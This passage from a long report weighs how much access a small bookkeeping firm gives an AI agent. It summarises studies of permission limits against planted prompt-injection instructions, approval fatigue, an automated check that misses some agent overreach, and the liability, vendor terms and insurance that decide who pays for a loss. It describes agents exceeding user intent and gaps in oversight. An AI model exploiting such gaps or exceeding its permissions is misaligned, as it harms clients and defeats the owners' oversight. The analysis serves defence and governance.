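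Each of the 15 permissions counted for one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31. Limits based only on the employee's department left an average of about 22 points per task, a reduction of 27.9%. Adding the task-based prediction left fewer than five, a reduction of 84.4%. Department limits leave more access because they have to cover everything the staff might do, and a single task usually needs very little of that.

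But 23% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it includes necessary permissions that were removed. No agent carried out any of the tasks, so the study doesn't show how many harmful actions the limits would have prevented.

Replacing the trained model with Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced one type of error but increased the other. The trained model on its own withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%, compared with 11% and 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5. No version met the standard for a usable system that Noyan had set before the tests, which was to withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks while granting few unnecessary ones.

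Noyan also tested fixed bans on dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading the company database and contacting outside websites. Without the task-based prediction, the bans reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. A ban that applied only when an agent tried to use the second permission should avoid nearly all of these errors, though Noyan has not tested one.

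### How closely the tests resemble a small firm's work

AgentDojo is the closest match to the 12-person bookkeeping consultancy, since its agents read messages, handle files and make payments. The personnel task in ToolPrivBench would also be familiar in any office. But agents encounter tool failures or planted instructions far more often in these benchmarks than in everyday work. The ordinary tools in Parkinson and colleagues' main tests always failed the first time, and every attack version in AgentDojo contains a planted instruction. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing limits but don't show how often an agent will misbehave in everyday work.

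The tests also leave out the consultancy's most awkward problem, keeping its clients' information separate. Noyan's 15 permissions include one for reading a database, but it doesn't distinguish sensitive data from harmless data. A limit like this could let the bookkeeper's agent read ledgers for a payment reminder and still leave it able to open Harbour Café's ledger while working for the joiner.

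Newer models also resist planted instructions better than GPT-4o did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on its latest models succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts, even without extra safeguards. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against the current ones might succeed more often. An owner with an up-to-date agent should still expect AgenTRIM-style limits to prevent fewer attacks than the drop from 24.3% to 2.3% suggests, because fewer would succeed without the limits.

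### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Apparently they object much more often when asked about something they can judge, such as how to approach a whole job, than when asked to approve yet another technical command in a long series.

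Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a bookkeeper looking at her own client's invoice. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was making an automated check the default in place of approval requests. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss.

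The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned then that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

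People did better in a preregistered experiment, whose analysis the researchers had fixed in advance, but step-by-step approval was still a weak barrier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants who approved each step accepted 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40.3%. Each of them saw only seven such actions, so they had less time to get bored.

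People who wrote their own rules in advance blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than people who approved each step. The gap was 25 percentage points in results from the first 94 participants, though only 16 of them had written rules. Owners may be poor at predicting what an agent will try.

Many people eventually turn permission requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that flaws in user review were a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises a whole script without seeing its contents.

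*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, suggests that users may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit or pressure to finish, rather than because they trust it more. Vendors should therefore be wary of treating 50 approvals as a reason to stop asking. The study also suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could undo the action. "Send this invoice (cannot be recalled)" would probably get more attention than "Allow tool call?"

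Some agents make fewer approval requests by grouping related actions or asking the user to approve a whole plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But asking less often can also let attacks through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents that make payments, using a policy of asking only about amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without asking. The exact figure means little because the simulation relied on an assumption about how quickly people tire of reviewing requests.

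A bookkeeper can find out whether she still reads the agent's proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect proposal and blocking it before it takes effect. For example, a colleague could change a joiner's £630 invoice to £6,300 in a test account and see whether she approves it. If she does, the agent is in practice acting alone, even if its settings require her approval.

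Changes to default settings can have the same effect. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans, including the Team plan. An owner who relies on being asked before an invoice goes out needs to check that her approval is still required.

### A rule for choosing an access level

An owner can compare levels of access by estimating what each is worth in a year and subtracting what it costs:

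Net value = V − A − (p × L)

V is the yearly value of the work the agent does at that level, A is the cost of the time people spend on approvals, p is the chance of a serious loss in a year, and L is the size of that loss. The last term is the average yearly loss over many years.

The following figures for the 12-person consultancy are invented. At the middle level, the agent acts alone when the firm can undo the action, and a person approves everything else.

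| Access level | Yearly value | Cost of approvals | Chance of serious loss | Size of loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting only | $20,000 | – | 0.1% | $20,000 | $19,980 |
| Acting, with approval of irreversible actions | $30,000 | $3,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $26,750 |
| Full access | $34,000 | $0 | 5% | $200,000 | $24,000 |

The time spent checking drafts is already subtracted from the value of the first level. At the middle level, $3,000 pays for 60 hours of approvals at $50 an hour. At one minute each, that is 3,600 approvals a year, or about 14 per working day, few enough that someone could plausibly still read each request.

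Full access produces the most work but comes second after its average loss of $10,000 a year. It would beat the middle level only if its chance of a serious loss were below about 3.6%:

($34,000 − $26,750) ÷ $200,000 = 3.6%

We can't tell from the incident counts whether the chance of a $50,000 loss is 2% or 5% a year, so the choice between full access and the middle level is close to a guess. We can be much more confident that the middle level is better than drafting only, because it remains better until its chance of such a loss reaches about 14% a year.

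### What would change the answer

| Change to the invented figures | Drafting only | With approval | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19,980 | $26,750 | $24,000 |
| Better models halve every chance of loss | $19,990 | $26,875 | $29,000 |
| Better backups reduce every loss by a quarter | $19,985 | $26,813 | $26,500 |
| Higher stakes double every loss | $19,960 | $26,500 | $14,000 |
| The approver stops reading | $19,980 | $17,000 | $24,000 |

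Better models improve the results of full access the most, because it carries the most risk. If every chance of loss fell by about 28%, full access would be as good as the middle option. But owners tend to give a better agent more important work, and if they double the stakes while the chance of loss halves, the ranking goes back to what it was.

Backups also make wide access somewhat more attractive. They can restore a deleted ledger but can't recall 400 payslips that have already been sent, so the example assumes that they remove only a quarter of the loss. For a firm whose agent handles nothing confidential and sends nothing to outsiders, backups might remove most of the loss, so full access could be the sensible choice.

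The last row assumes that approving requests without reading them leaves the firm with the same risk as full access. The firm then pays $3,000 a year for approving requests and gets less work done than with full access, so the middle level becomes the worst of the three. An owner who knows she won't read the requests would do better to choose drafting only or to withhold the dangerous permissions.

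Averages can also mislead a small firm. A large company with hundreds of agents can treat a 5% annual chance of losing $200,000 as a cost of $10,000 a year. The consultancy would lose nothing in most years, but a single loss of that size could bankrupt it. An owner should first rule out any access level whose worst plausible loss the firm couldn't survive, then compare the average costs of the rest. She should also include her clients' losses, or full access will look cheaper than it is.

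### The case for wide access

Requiring human approval can slow an agent's work, which is one argument for wide access. An agent that needs approval at 7 p.m. may have to wait until morning. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) rates human approval high on security, but also high on delay and low on the autonomy it leaves the agent. Anthropic says business customers who use its automated check instead of approval requests complete about 25% more sets of code changes.

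Narrow permissions also block legitimate work. If the consultancy's agent did 2,000 tasks a year and 23% lacked a permission, as in Noyan's tests, someone would have to step in 460 times. At two minutes each, that would take about 15 hours and cost around $770. The cost would be higher if each interruption left a client waiting. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agents, describes one developer who replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow to reduce risk. The workflow may be safer, but it can't handle the unusual cases that made an agent attractive.

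A bookkeeper who approves every reminder could also lose clients to a firm that charges less because its agents work unattended. If most people approve dangerous commands when asked, the cautious firm may lose those clients without getting the protection it wanted.

That last argument is the best one, but it counts against relying on approvals, not against limits in general. A login that can't delete invoices works even when nobody is paying attention, and the more actions the bookkeeper blocks this way, the fewer approval requests she has to read.

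The claims about speed are weaker. The 25% figure comes from comparing customers who chose the automated check with those who didn't, and the keenest users probably chose it first. In the invented example, going from the middle level to full access adds only $4,000 of work to the middle level's $30,000. Demirer and colleagues' study of programmers also found that most of the measured benefit came from agents whose work a person still reviewed before release.

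A rival's success with unrestricted agents is weak evidence that they are safe. If the chance of a serious loss were 5% each year, a firm would have a 77% chance of going five years without one. Most firms that took the risk would therefore appear to have chosen well for years, and those that suffered a loss might not disclose it.

Even enthusiasts tend to keep some limits. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he uses the automated check for all his coding because he doesn't want to "click approve all the time". But he reviews each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams. Similarly, the bookkeeper could let the agent sort transactions unattended but personally read anything that goes to a client.

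She can also widen access gradually, one kind of action at a time. Suppose she carefully reads 500 payment reminders and finds nothing to correct. By a standard statistical rule, she can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than about 3 in 500 (0.6%) wrong. If a wrong reminder only means an apologetic phone call, that error rate is low enough to let the agent send reminders alone, with a daily cap. It would be far too high for payslips, where one mistake could expose the pay details of a client's entire staff.

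## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

The firm that used the agent usually has to pay first. Its clients bear any loss the firm can't pay for or isn't liable for, because the agent's suppliers cap their own liability at small sums. Insurance may cover part of the loss, but insurers are rewriting their policies to deal with AI. An owner who expects others to bear part of a loss has less reason to limit the agent's access.

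Suppose the bookkeeping consultancy's agent deletes a year of entries from the joiner's ledger, and the backup is useless. The joiner pays another firm $12,000 to rebuild his books. He loses a further $8,000 because he can't prove what some customers owe him.

### The firm and its clients

The joiner's contract is with the bookkeeper, so he claims the $20,000 from her. Under English and American law, a professional generally has to work with reasonable care, and he would argue that a careful bookkeeper doesn't let an agent delete entries without a working backup.

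A business would struggle to blame its agent for a loss. Air Canada tried something similar after its website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of its website against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

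The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned something a chatbot told a customer, whereas the bookkeeper's agent deleted records. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't show whether well-written terms would have protected it.

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review of American law by the law firm Dickinson Wright, predicts that US courts will reach the same result. An influential summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Nearly every state also has a law that can bind a firm to a contract its software made, even if no person saw it. If the bookkeeper's agent clicks "I agree" on a supplier's website, she is probably bound by the terms.

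No court seems to have decided yet who pays when a business's agent deletes data or sends something it shouldn't, and no public settlement seems to have addressed the question. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI, one by a nonprofit under California's computer access law and one by Florida's attorney general, but both were still pending in November 2026. Both concern how a developer controls its models, so even a judgment might not help the joiner much.

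The joiner may not recover the full $20,000 even if he is right. Accountants often limit their liability in their contracts with clients. If the bookkeeper's contract limits hers to $10,000, he bears the other $10,000. A British court could refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in her standard terms, but he would have to pay a lawyer to challenge it. Large firms don't necessarily compensate clients in full either, as Deloitte's 22% refund to the Australian government shows.

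People who have no contract with the agent's user have a harder time recovering their losses. If the agent had leaked the payslips of the joiner's employees, they might have to sue the bookkeeper for negligence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, cites a former US Federal Trade Commission official who explains that such a claim needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a link between the failure and the injury. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* points out that an agent working across several companies' systems can harm people its user has never heard of, which makes the duty hard to establish. It would be easier to establish for the payslips, since the bookkeeper knows whose pay records she holds.

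### The consultant and the suppliers

Suppose an outside consultant had set up the agent and given it permission to delete. The bookkeeper could try to recover from him what she paid the joiner. She would have to show that he had promised narrower access, or that a competent consultant would have set it up that way. He would reply that she clicked "allow" and never asked him to change anything. A list of permissions that both had signed would settle much of this argument.

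The consultant's contract probably limits his liability too. If he installed the same faulty agent for 25 clients, he could face 25 claims at once and run out of money after paying the first few.

The ledger's vendor has a good defence, because its software carried out a valid request from a valid login. The agent's supplier can argue that the ledger was at fault. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim responsibility for other companies' features, and under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers use connected apps at their own risk. A bookkeeper who can't tell which product failed may get nothing from either the vendor or the supplier.

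Anthropic also limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At $100 a month that is $1,200, or 6% of the joiner's loss. The customer may not recover even that, because the terms exclude claims for lost data and lost profits. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims over intellectual property, such as copyright, but not against claims from a client whose ledger has disappeared. European and British customers have to take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin, and everyone else to one in San Francisco, which few small firms would do for $1,200.

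OpenAI's terms for agents, updated in November 2026, make the user responsible for what an agent does on their behalf, including purchases. The user must also set suitable limits and review the agent's actions. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has the same 12-month limit, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also rules out any liability for beta features, and companies often release new agent features as betas.

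Since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made businesses that use its products "solely responsible" for mistakes by the AI features in those products, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Separate terms for Meta's customer-service agents require the business to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone makes a claim over the agent's work. If Harbour Café's WhatsApp agent misstated its refund policy, the café could owe money to both the customer and Meta.

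Anthropic's customers face a similar risk if they break its usage policy, because the commercial terms require them to defend Anthropic against any resulting claims. Since 12 November 2026, the policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about people (Marks & Clerk, *Be Nice To Claude*, 2026). A firm that turns off a required human check could therefore have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own.

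All these limits apply only as far as the law allows. But a small firm would need a lot of money to challenge them in court, and it can't realistically negotiate better ones.

### What insurance covers

A firm may have several policies and still find that none of them clearly covers the joiner's loss.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Problem with the joiner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries, damage to physical property, defamation | Lost data usually doesn't count as physical property |
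| Professional indemnity | Clients' claims over faulty work | The insurer may have excluded AI |
| Cyber | Break-ins, leaks and the cost of recovering from them | Nobody broke in |
| AI liability | The AI failures that the policy lists | Few firms have one |

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the American market, published three optional AI exclusions for general liability insurance that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The second applies only to personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and the third to injury or damage from a firm's products or finished work, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*.

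The second of these forms, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, which could include injury from a defamatory email that an agent drafted and a person approved. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. These exclusions matter less to a bookkeeper than the publicity suggests, because her general policy probably wouldn't have paid for a deleted ledger anyway.

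Professional indemnity insurance, often called errors and omissions cover in the US, fits the joiner's claim best. Many traditional policies still cover losses involving AI, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), but some insurers want to exclude such losses from this type of insurance too. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that W.R. Berkley proposed wording for its liability policies that would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also sought permission for exclusions but said it had no plans to use them.

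An exclusion that broad would apply to careful firms as well as careless ones. The bookkeeper would lose her cover even if the agent only drafted invoices and she read every one. She should therefore check for new wording when her policy comes up for renewal. National Law Review's *Client Alert* warns that owners may think they are renewing the same cover when the insurer has moved AI into an exclusion or a separate add-on.

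Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, have added wording that expressly covers some AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, describes two gaps. Cyber policies are generally written for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not pay when a firm's own agent deletes records with a valid credential, as one did at PocketOS. The limit for AI claims can also be far below the policy's main limit, such as $500,000 in a $5 million policy. That limit would be plenty for the joiner, but it might not cover a fault that affected all 40 clients.

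Insurers also worry about faults that affect many firms at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. Some policies exclude such events, so a firm could have no cover when its consultant and competitors are also short of money.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Munich Re covers firms that build or use AI models, and that the broker Founder Shield adds cover for AI malfunctions to professional policies. Lloyd's of London launched Armilla's policies in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Armilla tests a customer's AI for weaknesses before insuring it and turns down some risks, such as medical diagnosis.

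Cowbell's planned policy for small American firms comes closest to what the bookkeeper needs. According to National Law Review, it can cover misdirected payments, runaway AI bills, the cost of correcting an agent's output, and claims by others. It also covers agents that exceed their authority. An owner who has given her agent full authority and turned off approvals should ask whether the policy's exact wording would still cover a deletion, since the agent would not have exceeded its authority.

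### What the law asks of a small firm

In the EU, the AI Act's main duties for firms that use AI concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. An agent that drafts invoices normally falls outside them. Data protection law, which is nearly the same in Britain, matters much more to the bookkeeper. She must keep clients' personal data suitably secure. If payslips leak or disappear, she must tell the client promptly, and the client usually has 72 hours to report the breach to the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The employees can claim compensation. Britain has no general law on AI agents, so the joiner would rely on contract and negligence.

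The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't help a business that loses its own data. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim against the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. A family might have a claim if a faulty program destroyed their photos. But companies can't claim under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so the joiner couldn't claim for his ledger even if he were a sole trader claiming in his own name.

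The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright, so contract, negligence, consumer protection and data breach laws apply. Laws against hacking generally require intent, so they are poorly suited to an accidental deletion. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make developers and businesses liable for hacking by their agents. The bill wouldn't help the joiner much, because his bookkeeper was allowed to open the ledger.

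Two prominent state laws apply to developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so neither law imposes duties on a 12-person consultancy that only uses an agent.

### Why sharing the loss changes the choice

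In the earlier example, acting with approval was the best level of access once every loss counted. The owner may choose differently if clients bear half of each loss, as the joiner did:

| Access level | Net value for everyone | Net value for the owner | Clients' average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting only | $19,980 | $19,990 | $10 |
| Acting, with approval of irreversible actions | $26,750 | $26,875 | $125 |
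| Full access | $24,000 | $29,000 | $5,000 |

Full access is now worth $2,125 a year more to the owner than having the agent act with approval, but it costs her clients an extra $4,875 a year, so together they are $2,750 worse off. Even a careful owner could choose full access, because she is better off financially with it.

With these figures, she prefers full access whenever she bears less than about 72% of a loss. Her real share may be higher than her contract suggests, since clients tend to leave after losing their books. It may also be lower, because some clients will never notice a loss or trace it to her agent.

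### Testing the remedies

If the owner were liable for every loss and could pay, she would go back to acting with approval. But suppose the consultancy has only $60,000 to lose. If an accident under full access costs $200,000, the firm pays the first $60,000 and closes. Its average yearly loss is then $3,000 instead of $10,000, and full access nets the owner $31,000, compared with $26,750 for acting with approval. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In this example, liability no longer deters the owner from choosing full access once the firm has less than $145,000 to lose, and many firms with 12 employees have less than that.

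Suppliers have more money than the small firms they sell to, and they control the settings that most customers never change. But a supplier can't easily find out whether a bookkeeper has tested her backups. If the supplier had to pay for every loss, she would have nothing to lose by giving the agent full access. Making suppliers liable for unsafe defaults, and firms liable for how they use the agent, would give both a reason to be careful.

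Insurance covers losses that a business can't afford, and some professional bodies already require their members to have it. It improves the owner's choice of access only if the premium depends on how much access the agent has. If she paid the same premium at every level and the insurer bore every loss, she would have $34,000 with full access and $27,000 with approval before paying the premium, so she would choose full access. If the insurer charged the average loss, the premium would be $10,000 with full access and $250 with approval, and she would choose approval.

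The insurer also has to know which level she uses. A test before the policy starts won't detect a setting she changes later. A better condition would be that the agent has a separate login with no permission to delete, because the insurer could check the ledger's records after an accident to see whether she had complied.

Keith reports that panellists discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, similar to an American law on nuclear accidents. Requiring small firms to carry a modest amount of cover would at least ensure that a client who wins a claim gets paid, but it would add a fixed cost even for firms whose agents do nothing risky.

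Clients could protect themselves by contract. The joiner could ask the bookkeeper to promise that her agent can't delete his entries and that a person will approve every message to his customers. He could check the first promise by looking at the agent's role in his ledger. But full access costs each of her 40 clients only about $122 a year on average, which is less than a lawyer would charge to write the clause. The bookkeeper could more easily offer the protection herself. If she raised each client's yearly fee by $60 and kept the approval step, she would earn $275 more than with full access, and each client would be about $62 better off.

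That offer depends on clients believing her, and most can't judge an agent's settings. A professional body could help by writing a standard clause for its members, so the joiner wouldn't need to know what a token is.

Safer vendor defaults protect clients even when the owner is careless or has no money. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, now covers every customer. If defaults like this cut the yearly chance of a serious loss under full access from 5% to 2%, full access would be worth $30,000 to everyone combined, more than letting the agent act with approval, and the owner's selfish choice would also be the best one overall.

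Vendors have little financial reason to make such changes while their contracts cap their liability at a year's fees. Few small firms could pressure them with a complaint as widely read as the one about PocketOS. Insurers can press harder for safer defaults, because they pay for the same kind of accident at many firms and could charge less to those that use safer software.
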